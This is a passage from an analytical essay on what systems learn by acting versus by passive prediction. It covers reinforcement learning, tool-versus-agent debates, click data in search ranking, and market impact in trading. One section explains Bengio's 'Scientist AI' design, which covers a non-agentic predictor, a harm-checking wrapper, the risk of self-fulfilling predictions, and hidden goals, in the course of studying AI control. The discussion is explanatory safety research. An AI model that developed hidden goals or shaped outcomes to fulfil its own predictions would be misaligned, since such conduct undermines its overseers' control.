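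A pass or a fail, on the other hand, is entirely about whether the attempt worked. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this difference to answer Ord and Patel. The signal in reinforcement learning is tiny, but all of it is relevant to success at the task, whereas pretraining mixes the useful signal with much that is irrelevant to any particular task. So a few bits can greatly improve a model that was already close to being able to do the task, though they can't teach it a language from scratch. Patel also concedes that these bits are valuable, but he adds that a model only gets them once it succeeds reasonably often.

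The main evidence in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* is weaker than it looks. Developers can let a model attempt problems, keep the successful attempts and train the model to predict their tokens. According to the essay, this works less well than reinforcement learning even though the model learns from every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that too. The filtered method also discards the failures, so it may do worse because the model never learns what to avoid.

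Better evidence comes from measuring how much a model has to change. *LoRA Without Regret* tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned more slowly than the full model. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion. The run on one dataset could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. The result fits the information argument, but it is a weak test because the add-on had much more capacity than it needed to store that information.

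In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, of 16 bits each, in a model with 7.6 billion parameters, so everything the model kept from training had to fit into 208 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training on written solutions.

The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model on GSM8K, 76% and 88.2%. If the higher one is right, reinforcement learning added only about three points and supervised training lowered the score. The gain is clearer on the harder tests. Training 13 parameters by reinforcement learning raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

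A mathematics course wouldn't fit into 208 bits, so most of what the model needed must have been in its parameters already, and the training made it use what it had. This is good evidence for Reading 3, at least for this kind of problem. Morris and colleagues note that the Qwen models they used may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed larger updates for the same task. Finding the 13 numbers also took about 90,000 attempts by the model, based on the settings they report for GSM8K.

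Acting can still teach a lot, because the formula H(p) limits only what a *score* can carry, and a system that acts usually observes much more than a score. A cook whose sauce fails can see whether it is thin, grainy or brown at the bottom, and a program that crashes produces an error message. Patel's example is an entrepreneur who has learned far more from starting several companies than whether each one succeeded. The low figures for reinforcement learning come largely from training methods that reduce a long attempt to one number.

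### Tools that advise and agents that act

These quantities bear on an older argument about whether a system that only gives advice could be as capable as one that acts. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would compare the possible routes and show the best one, and the user would decide whether to drive it. Karnofsky described both kinds of system as two-step procedures:

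1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, based on an existing data set D.
2. A tool then reports A to a person, with an explanation. An agent carries out A.

If the first step is the same for the tool and the agent, the tool is no less intelligent. The weak point is the word "existing", which implies that the data D would be the same whether or not the system can act. Google Maps doesn't really fit this description because, as Gwern points out, drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and their phones then report the new traffic back to it.

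Gwern objects to tools on economic grounds, because people who approve every action slow a system down, and also because he expects tools to learn less than agents. An agent can decide what data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each, so it should end up knowing more. In what he calls a trivial proof, Gwern argues that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, exactly as a tool does. It can therefore match the tool, and it can do better when acting helps.

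The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and enough time ahead of it for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses. These conditions matter in practice because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a developer has to find a good system on a limited budget. A cook who is free to experiment can always decide to read instead, but she may already have spent her egg money finding out that reading was better. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, may need more data and can need far more computing power to train, but he claims that they end up better and that the difference probably grows as problems get harder.

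Much of his evidence also concerns "actions" that stay inside the computer, such as attention, which lets a network focus on parts of its input, and procedures that choose the next batch of training examples. Language models learn to use attention by predicting text. Karnofsky's tool could use both attention and these procedures and still only give advice.

In the remaining cases, a system has to act to get the data. Gwern's example of a robot arm is like the cook's search for a narrow band. Random arm movements almost never grip anything, so a record of them contains almost no successes to learn from, whereas an agent can improve on its best attempt so far. This is a good argument against learning from random data, but a weaker one against learning from people, whose records contain plenty of successful grips.

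Gwern writes that Go programs trained only on human games can have serious trouble with lines of play so bad that good players avoid them, because the records contain no examples of how to respond. This supports Reading 2 and is the same problem the imitators had when Mario got stuck against an obstacle. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human record contained. But Go is an easy case for learning by acting, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and losing a game does almost no harm.

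The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that agents and tools are specialised for different jobs. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but argues that most of the learning comes from prediction on fixed data. He describes an agent built on a model like GPT-4 as an "intelligence forklift" with light adaptations on top, where the forklift, the model itself, accounts for 99.9% of the computing power. A model can make trillions of small updates while it reads, but not if each one has to wait for an action and its result.

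The information figures support Barak here, and Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". They disagree less about how to begin than about what acting adds later. Barak's 99.9% doesn't settle that, because the share of computing power used in a stage of training doesn't measure how much ability that stage adds. Morris and colleagues changed 13 numbers out of billions and got about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model. The percentage also describes an earlier generation of models, and Ord reports a massive shift towards reinforcement learning since then.

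Barak's argument is strongest as a version of Reading 4 in which text is a more efficient way to learn most things. It doesn't apply to facts that no text contains, such as how hot the cook's left-hand ring gets. Gwern's argument also supports Reading 4, but in a version where acting is more efficient once the learner knows enough to choose good experiments. Both can be right about different stages of learning. The cook needed 14 sauces to find each edge of the band when she had a recipe, but hundreds just to find the band without one.

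### A predictor that never acts

If a system could learn enough by prediction alone, developers might get its benefits without building agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is working on a design that depends on this being possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form causal theories to explain the data and use them to answer questions, without goals of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, published a more formal version in July 2026.

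*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three parts. The first part sorts the training data. It records direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts. For nearly everything else, it records only that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time, leaving open whether the claim is true.

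The second part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement y is true in a context x. Ideally,

Q(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the data set and P₀ is what the system assumed before it saw any data. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

The third part is ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely harm is if the user gets the answer than if they get none. If the extra risk is too high, the code withholds the answer.

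The Predictor must learn only from how well it explains the fixed data, and never from what happens after somebody uses its answers, a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training that rewarded predictions for how events turned out after their release could likewise encourage self-fulfilling predictions.

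The sorting step should help with one problem from the prize-and-frog game, where the imitator treated its own choice as evidence about the prize. A system that records "the model claimed that cheeseburgers are on the menu" doesn't have to treat the claim as fact. The Predictor would still have to estimate how much each speaker knew.

#### Where experiments fit

No amount of honest prediction gets around the limits of the records. From the hospital's drug records, even a perfect Predictor couldn't tell whether the drug does harm or has no effect. It could still help to plan an experiment that would settle the question. The published design puts any agency that the system needs into the surrounding code, and that code could ask the Predictor how likely each result of a possible experiment is. For an unknown fact h and an experiment e with possible results o, it would then look for the largest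 value of

H(h) − Σₒ P(o | e) H(h | o, e)

which is the amount by which the experiment should reduce the uncertainty about h. For the cook's dial, this rule picks the middle of the remaining stretch every time. A system could therefore make the saving from 1,000 sauces to 10 with a Predictor that never learned to act, as long as its probabilities were accurate and somebody cooked the sauces.

The system as a whole would no longer be a passive learner, though. If the results go into the next data set, the Predictor's answers help determine what the next Predictor learns from. Bengio and colleagues rule out any loop in which the model's released outputs generate its training signal. Read strictly, this might exclude such experiments, but a looser reading would allow them if the results are treated only as measurements to explain and never as rewards. Letting people choose the experiments would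 reduce the problem, but if they follow the system's advice, they are still part of a loop.

As of 2026, the work is mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. They specify what the sorting step must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm, and LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical testing. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* classes Scientist AI as a "bounded service" that stays under human control, and lists bad advice, persuasion and excessive trust as the risks of such services. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method is unlikely to work and would probably run into the same alignment failures as agents.

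Reading 4 isn't a serious threat to Scientist AI, whose supporters might accept slower or more expensive learning in exchange for safety. Reading 3 isn't either, because the surrounding code determines how each prediction is used. Reading 2 would be much more damaging. The safety check relies on the Predictor to estimate the harm from actions that may have no precedent, and passive records are least informative about those actions. The safety proof doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data.

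## Search engines: what clicks teach that documents do not

Like Google Maps, a search engine only gives advice, but its ranked list influences what people read, and the engine can learn from what they do next.

When somebody types "hollandaise", a search engine shows a ranked list of pages from its index, a stored collection of web pages and information about them. The user might click on a result and read for five minutes, come straight back and try another, or search for "hollandaise curdled" instead. The engine records these responses and uses them to rank results for later users. It can move up the pages that people chose for the same query, and its developers can retrain the ranking algorithm on the accumulated records.

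### What users add to the documents

A search engine can learn a lot about a page before anyone clicks on it. The words on the page show what it is about, and links from other sites suggest whether it is good. A recipe that many cookery sites link to, for example, is probably good.

Documents are less informative than clicks about what people want when they type a short query. People who type "hollandaise" may want a recipe, a jar from the supermarket, or help with a sauce that has gone wrong. What most of them want can also change within a day. If a supermarket recalls its jars in the morning, clicks often show within hours whether most of these people want the recall notice or still want a recipe, which news reports of the recall don't show.

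In *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about Google's dominance of web search, the court found that user data provides "a strong proxy for users' intent". Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes further findings that Google used these data to crawl more websites, expand its index, re-rank results and keep them up to date. Users' responses therefore affect which documents the engine has, as well as how it ranks them. By contrast, the court found that Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, draws on data feeds, some of them from other companies, and not directly on user data.

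### Why raw clicks mislead

Users rarely look at every result. They tend to start at the top and stop early, so a good page in a low position gets few clicks. A simple model of this is

P(click at position k) = P(user examines position k) × relevance

where relevance is the probability that a user who has looked at the result will click on it.

In an invented example, page A is where users look 90% of the time, and 18% of searchers click on it. Page B is further down, where users look only 20% of the time, and 10% click on it. A's click rate is nearly twice B's, but dividing each click rate by how often users look there gives a relevance of 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 for A and 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 for B. People who notice B are therefore more than twice as likely to want it as people who notice A.

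An engine that ranks by raw clicks will keep A above B, and A will keep getting more clicks because it is on top. Having more users only adds to the apparent evidence for the wrong order. The hospital's drug records were misleading because of how doctors prescribed, but here the engine's own earlier rankings distort the data it learns from.

### Giving rare clicks more weight

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for position by counting each click 1/p times, where p, the propensity, is the probability that a user examined that position. A click on A then counts as 1.11 clicks and a click on B as 5. Over 1,000 searches, A's 180 clicks count as 200 and B's 100 clicks count as 500. These are the numbers we would expect if every user had looked at both pages. The method works in general because a page of relevance r gets a click with probability p × r, so each showing contributes on average

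(p × r) × (1/p) = r

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) used this idea to train a ranking algorithm, and reported that the algorithm performed well despite noisy clicks and errors in the propensities. According to *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020), a model trained this way converges to the one that true relevance labels would have produced.

The correction makes estimates right on average but less precise. After 1,000 searches, the typical error in the relevance estimate is about 0.013 for A and 0.047 for B. The error is larger for B because its estimate relies on fewer clicks and multiplies each by five. For a query that somebody enters once a week, 1,000 searches take 19 years. The weights also can't help a page that the engine never shows, because that page gets no clicks.

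The ranking also depends on the propensities. If users actually examine B's position 60% of the time, B's relevance is only 0.17 and the engine should keep A on top.

### Finding out where people look

An ordinary log may not be enough to estimate the propensities. If page A always appears in the same position, the log would show the same 18% click rate for a mediocre page that nearly everyone looks at (0.9 × 0.2) and an excellent page that few people notice (0.2 × 0.9).

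The most direct solution is to change the ranking on purpose. The engine could swap A and B for a random share of users, which in the invented example would give these click rates:

| | In the high position | In the low position |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | 18% | 4% |
| Page B | 45% | 10% |

Both pages get 4.5 times as many clicks in the high position. The pages haven't changed, so users must examine that position 4.5 times as often. The swap doesn't show the actual examination rates, since 45% and 10% would give the same ratio as 90% and 20%. But the ratio is enough for ranking, because halving both rates would double both relevance estimates and B would still rank higher.

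Randomly chosen users see the swapped list, so this is an intervention in Pearl's sense. *An engine not a camera* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on Google. It compared how often people clicked on results in the first six positions under the default order and under swapped orders, to measure how much a search engine can redirect web traffic just by rearranging results. A search engine that swaps results gives some users a worse list whenever the original order was right.

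Interleaving is another way to experiment. Two ranking methods take turns adding results to a single list, and a coin toss decides which goes first. Users click without knowing which method supplied which result. On average both methods get equally good positions, so the engine can compare the clicks each one gets without estimating propensities.

Developers can also try to estimate propensity without experiments. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) trained two models together, one for relevance and one for propensity. If pages in a low position get fewer clicks than their estimated relevance would predict, the propensity model lowers its estimate for that position. The corrected clicks then improve the relevance model, which in turn improves the propensity estimates. This method requires similar pages to appear in different positions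 and clicks to follow the simple click model reasonably well.

*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) first used the joint method, but suggests that other distortions, such as the way results look on the page, invalid clicks and deliberate attacks, may have interfered with it. It then tried fixed weights based on the click rate at each position. The weights rose from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth. Taken literally, these weights mean that users examine the tenth result about 40% as often as the first. But search engines usually put better pages higher, so a difference in clicks between positions reflects relevance as well as attention.

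*To Model or to Intervene* (2019) compares methods that reweight recorded clicks with methods that experiment on the ranking. For reweighting, it assumes the propensities are known in advance, though they are hard to get from recorded clicks alone.

### How much more data helps

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for the same queries with the same algorithm and index but different fractions of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Human assessors rated the top five results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

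For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's ratings were similar to those of Google and Bing. Rare queries, which each came up about once a week on average, made up 74% of the traffic. Cliqz's results for these were clearly worse than Google's, and they were still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

The way the experiment removed data may exaggerate this difference somewhat. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved the number of clicks recorded for each page and rounded down, so a page with a single click lost it. Deleting half the clicks at random would have kept about half of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues give reasons to think their estimates are too low overall, mainly that Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets. The two errors work in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is larger.

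Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, tested whether a search engine improves more from clicks when it has more data on the users who click. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010 and counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result. They used the last click because people tend to try the top result first anyway. For search terms that started with a 25% success rate and that people entered 10,000 times during the month, success rose by about 8 percentage points when the users had long search histories and by 4.8 points when they had short ones.

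One explanation is that a click from a familiar user is more informative, because the engine can relate it to what similar people chose. But users weren't randomly assigned to search terms, and frequent searchers may enter queries that are easier to improve. Schäfer and Sapi argue that a fixed difference in difficulty couldn't explain their results, because the gap between the two groups grew with the number of searches. A difference that also grew with the number of searches could still explain them.

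Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the value of click data for Bing, a much larger engine than Cliqz. They followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing over a year and measured how often users clicked on the top result. Comparing only early and late searches would mislead, because the users may want different things. People who search for a news event in its first hour may want to read about it, while those who search a month later may only want to check the date, which they can do without clicking.

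The researchers therefore used only the changes in clicks that they could predict from which result was on top. This gives a causal estimate without an experiment if extra data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order. They found that the click rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. By their formula, each doubling adds about half a percentage point. If Bing had Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

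Allcott and colleagues call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their work. It covers only new queries, so applying it to very popular ones means extrapolating. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

Their main finding is that forcing Google to share data would hardly change market shares, but this is a poor guide to what clicks teach. In an experiment with paid volunteers, they reversed the order of Bing's results for some users. Those users rated the results as less relevant, yet Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. If people keep using Bing when its results are reversed, we can't learn much about a smaller improvement from whether they switch search engines.

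The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 searches to 100 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Cliqz had so few searches for rare queries that a little more data would have helped, whereas Bing had so many that it would need several times more for a noticeable gain. Klein and colleagues also cite a randomised trial at a small Chinese search engine, in which clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6% after it lost access to the market leader's data. Clicks fell even though the engine's algorithm could adjust to the loss, so the data had some value that it couldn't easily replace.

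### A court orders Google to share its clicks

In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken antitrust law through deals that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. The deals shut out rivals and gave Google "a massive scale advantage", according to the California Lawyers Association. In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its index and user data with "Qualified Competitors". The user data include which links people click and how long they hover over them. The court called such data "raw material" for Google, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

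The findings are good evidence that Google uses clicks in many parts of its search engine, but they don't measure how much worse its results would be without clicks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has worked with researchers on what would make search remedies effective, warned that the court had cut back the plaintiffs' data-sharing proposals so much that they might not work.

The order could eventually provide a large natural experiment, but it has been slow to take effect and cannot yet show whether Google's clicks would improve its rivals' results. Both sides appealed, and in October 2026 they asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026). The government wants a stricter remedy and objects to Google continuing to share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search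 Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Later in October, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta expressed concern that preparations for sharing the data were dragging on (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

### Could a better reader manage without clicks?

Language models might make click data less valuable. A model can estimate how well a page matches a query even if nobody has clicked on that page. This could help most with rare queries, where clicks are scarce but the wording is often specific. For example, "Hollandaise split after reheating in microwave" leaves little doubt about what the user wants. A model given news of a hollandaise recall might also infer that people who type "hollandaise" are looking for the recall notice, but confirming this would require their responses.

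The studies of Yahoo, Cliqz and Bing don't show how far this goes. All their data predate February 2023, when Bing integrated a version of ChatGPT. Klein and colleagues held Cliqz's algorithm fixed, so they measured how much that algorithm gained from clicks, not how many clicks a better algorithm would need. They did not determine whether more data alone would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level on rare queries.

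The Yahoo data allow a rough comparison between reading and clicking, because they include 659,000 pairs of queries and pages that human experts had judged for relevance. Schäfer and Sapi calculated two quality scores from these judgements, and their correlations with the click measure were 0.45 and 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The experts and the users evidently valued some of the same things, but the experts' judgements would often predict clicks poorly, and vice versa. This may be because experts can misjudge what a stranger wanted or because clicks are noisy. A language model that imitated the experts perfectly would still disagree with users wherever the experts did.

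A fair test would repeat the Cliqz experiment with a language model as the ranker. If the quality of rare results stayed the same as the researchers removed click data, what the model learned from text would have replaced the clicks. Real searchers would have to judge the results, because a second language model might make the same mistakes about what people want. The researchers would also need to know that the ranker had never been trained on clicks.

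### Learning from another engine's users

Cliqz also provides evidence that the learner doesn't have to be the one who acts. Its click data came from people who used its browser or browser extension, and covered their searches on any engine, including Google and Bing. Cliqz could therefore learn from responses to rankings it hadn't produced, and it matched Google on popular queries. The court's order also depends on this being possible, since Google's clicks would be useless to rivals if an engine could learn only from its own.

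Search therefore supports a narrow form of Reading 1. What people want when they type "hollandaise" today may not be in any document, so some search engine has to show them results and see what they click. A different engine can learn from those clicks. If a rival receives a log of Google's clicks that includes the order of the results, and that order varied randomly enough, it can correct for the effect of position, much like the doctor who learns from a drug trial by reading about it in a journal.

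But such a log contains no responses to pages that Google never showed, and a copy made on Tuesday won't help with searches about a product recall announced on Wednesday. A search engine with many users of its own can show a new page to a few hundred of them and see by the afternoon whether they wanted it.

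## Trading systems: a market answers the orders it receives

A trader who buys shares changes their price, because other traders notice the purchase and respond, whereas a search engine can show a new page to a few hundred people without changing the page. Exchanges record orders and prices in great detail, so a passive learner has plenty of data on what a market did, but much less on what the market would have done if the learner had been trading too.

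### Why a correct forecast can lose money

Predicting a price and making money on the prediction are different problems. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) gives an example from Nvidia's order book. Sellers were offering 713 shares at $27.22, the lowest price, and another 1,640 at $27.27. Someone who bought all 2,353 at once would pay about $27.255 on average, or 0.13% more than the lowest price. Even if she had correctly predicted a rise of 0.1%, she would lose money.

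Past prices don't show this cost, because she wasn't buying at the time. They also don't show whether anyone would have accepted an order she never sent, or how other traders would behave once she used her strategy regularly.

### What an order does to the price

Large investors usually split an order into many small ones and send them over minutes or hours. They avoid emptying the order book this way, but the price still moves against them as they trade. On average, the move follows a simple rule:

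cost ≈ Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the whole order, V is the number that everyone together trades in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (roughly, how much its price typically moves in a day), and Y is a number close to 1. Suppose the volatility is 2%, the order is 1% of daily volume and Y = 1. Then the cost is

2% × √0.01 = 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%

which wipes out a predicted gain of 0.1%.

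The rule gives the total price move from the first small order to the last, and the early orders cost less. If the price climbs along the same square-root curve during the purchase, the average cost is two-thirds of the total move, or 0.13%. This is still more than the predicted gain, and the trader also has to sell the shares later, which pushes the price down.

A small investor could still profit from this forecast, though it is useless to a large fund. If we ignore the cost of selling, the most profitable order is 0.25% of daily volume, at an average cost of 0.067%. The trader breaks even at about 0.56% of daily volume and loses money on anything larger.

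The evidence for the rule is unusually good. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used eight years of records from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They divided the records into 2,299 sets, each covering one stock for about four years, and found the power of Q/V that best fitted each set. The average was 0.489, and a simulation suggested that the small shortfall from 0.5 came from limited sample sizes. The average value of Y was 0.84, which would make the average cost in the example 0.11%.

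*Co-impact* (2018) finds that the rule holds fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. For very small orders, the cost is closer to proportional to size, according to *Order flow and price formation* (2021). *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that trading an order more slowly hardly changes the price move, as long as the order isn't too large a share of the trading during that time.

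### Learning the cost from other people's orders

Sato and Kanazawa worked out the rule from orders that other people had sent, so a trader can learn it without trading. But such records could mislead in the same way as the hospital's drug records. People may buy because they expect good news, and the price would then have risen even without their orders.

Maitrier and colleagues tested this by scrambling the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, which created artificial large orders out of purchases by unconnected people. The price moved by the same square-root rule. They conclude that impact is essentially "mechanical" and doesn't depend on what the buyer knows. This makes sense because orders on the exchange are anonymous, so other traders can't tell a well-informed purchase from a random one, and sellers tend to raise their prices after either.

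The scrambling doesn't fully replace an experiment, because somebody still had a reason for sending each small order. A firm could get cleaner evidence by buying and selling at random times and measuring what happened, but it would have to pay for every trade.

Most traders don't have data that identify accounts, but *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud, 2025) recovered the square-root rule by grouping anonymous public trades into artificial large orders. Simulations in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) support this method if the grouping procedure is chosen well. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026), by the independent researcher Vasaikar, found the same pattern for Apple shares in 178 days of the anonymous Nasdaq feed.

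Other attempts have been less successful. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) reports that standard models fitted to public data mispredict the costs of real large orders. It suggests that the models overestimate how much more buying each small purchase triggers. Trading firms normally estimate costs from records of real large orders, which are rarely public.

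The public data therefore seem to be a better guide to the shape of the rule than to the value of Y. Vasaikar's estimate of Y for Apple fell from 0.69 to 0.34 after a correction for bias. In the worked example, buying and later selling would cost about 0.18% with the higher value and 0.09% with the lower one. A trade with a predicted gain of 0.1% would lose money at the higher value and make a little at the lower one. This is Reading 2, in which a passive learner has the knowledge but perhaps not accurately enough to act on it. A firm's own trades would help it narrow the range.

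### Orders that nobody sent

Some exchanges, known as dark pools, hide their order books so that large orders attract less attention. A trader who wants to buy 500 shares has to send an order to learn anything about how many are for sale. If she gets 200, she learns that only 200 were available. If she gets all 500, she learns that at least 500 were available, but not how many more. Statisticians call this second kind of observation "censored".

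Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2012), in *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*, developed a method for dividing an order among several pools. It repeats these steps:

1. For each pool, estimate the probability that at least s shares are available, for every number s.
2. Assign the order one share at a time, always to the pool that is most likely to fill the next share.
3. Send the orders, see how many shares each pool fills, and update the estimates.

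The first step has to take censoring into account. Suppose a trader has sent 100 orders to a pool, and 84 of them found nothing. Of the other 16, six asked for one lot of shares and got it. Ten asked for two lots, of which six got both and four got only one. It would be a mistake to conclude that two lots are available 6% of the time, because the six small orders might have got a second lot if they had asked. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, uses only the ten larger orders to estimate how often a second lot follows the first:

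P(at least two lots) = 16/100 × 6/10 = 9.6%

The method must also try larger orders to learn how much is available. It therefore treats the first quantity it hasn't tested enough as if it were as likely to go through as the largest quantity it has tested enough. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the method eventually comes close to the best possible division nearly all the time.

The data came from a large US broker's orders to four dark pools. As in the example, 84% of the orders got no shares. The pools filled about 5% in part and 11% completely, so censoring affected few orders overall but about two-thirds of those that got any shares. The records are least informative about the pools and times with the most shares available.

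Ganchev and colleagues compared methods in a simulator built from these records. The records alone weren't enough, since nobody knows what would have happened if the broker had sent a larger order. With orders of 8,000 shares, their method filled 13.5%, nearly as much as a program that knew the simulator's true probabilities (13.6%). Dividing the orders equally among the pools filled 10.0%. A simpler learning method, which favoured pools that had filled anything at all, filled 11.9% on average, but for some stocks it got worse with experience. It undervalued pools that were usually empty but occasionally had a lot to sell.

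Ganchev and colleagues point out that these results are somewhat optimistic, because their method assumed the same type of probability distribution that the simulator used. As with clicks, a second broker could learn from the first one's orders, but only about the quantities the first broker had tried.

### Practice on a recorded market

Nevmyvaka and colleagues used reinforcement learning for a related problem, in which a program had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares of Amazon, Nvidia or Qualcomm within two or eight minutes. When selling, it could ask for a high price and risk finding no buyer, or accept less and sell at once. It could change its price several times, but at the deadline it had to sell any remaining shares at whatever prices buyers offered.

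The program learned from a year of recorded order books. It started with the last decision before the deadline, calculated the best price for each number of unsold shares, and then worked backwards. The training method assumed that the program's orders did not affect what happened next in the market, so the program could try every price in every recorded situation, which no real trader can do.

The researchers tested the program on another six months of records, comparing it with a strategy that set one well-chosen price and left it there until the deadline. The program's trading costs were 27% to 35.5% lower when it used only its remaining time and shares, and at least 50% lower in the best cases when it also used the state of the market.

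Information that helps a trading program predict its costs may do little to reduce them. The imbalance between the numbers of shares that people wanted to buy and sell predicted trading costs, but using it reduced those costs by only 0.13%, because the best price to ask was the same whatever the imbalance. The best action did depend on the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, and using that gap reduced costs by about 8%.

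This is practice in a simulator built from passive records, which is close to offline reinforcement learning. Nevmyvaka and colleagues take the good test results as evidence that ignoring the program's influence during training did little harm. That is reasonable for its direct effect on the order book, because in the tests the program's orders did use up orders in the simulated book. But the other traders kept sending the same orders as in the record, so the tests couldn't show whether real traders would have noticed the program and got in ahead of it.

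### When others trade on the same idea

Even an accurate estimate of market impact can become outdated if other traders copy the strategy. *Co-impact* finds that when several investors trade in the same direction at once, the square-root rule applies to their combined order. Suppose three others copy the trader in the worked example, each with an order of 1% of daily volume. The combined order is 4% of daily volume, so the price moves by 2% × √0.04 = 0.4%. This is twice as much as before, so her costs double even though she hasn't changed anything.

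Pairs trading may be a real example of a strategy that became less profitable as more traders copied it. Pairs traders bet that two prices that usually move together will converge again after drifting apart. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of this strategy on 40 years of data and a later test that extended the data to 48 years and found that profits had declined. Imitation could explain the decline, but so could changes in the market or good luck in the earlier years. Data from before a strategy became popular can't show how its popularity will affect its profits.

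### How backtests compare with later results

Traders usually test a strategy with a backtest, which calculates how much it would have earned on past data. But someone who tries enough strategies will find one that did well by chance. A common measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's return above the interest rate divided by its volatility. Over one year, luck alone can easily raise or lower this ratio by 1. If a trader tests ten independent, worthless strategies on a year of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on average, which would look excellent. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to reach after trying relatively few variants.

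*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies that users had developed on Quantopian, an online trading platform, with each strategy's performance over at least six later months. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the bigger the gap between the two results. The later results were also simulated, so the study measures overfitting to past prices and not what happens when real orders reach the market.

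Volatility and the largest past loss in the backtests were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio, and a machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17% of the variation. Wiecki defended backtests as a way to check how a strategy is built, for example whether it depends on the whole market rising.

### Language models as traders

Backtests of language models have the additional problem that the model may recall what happened instead of forecasting it. A model trained on text from 2024 may have learned how a company's shares did in 2022, and may use that when a researcher asks it to trade as though it were 2022. Giving it only news from before each decision doesn't remove what is already in its parameters. Hiding company names may help, but the safest test uses events that happened after the model's training ended.

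Li and colleagues re-examined two trading systems based on language models, FinMem and FinAgent. They began with the six months from October 2022 to April 2023, for which earlier work had reported good results.

| Return over the six months | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
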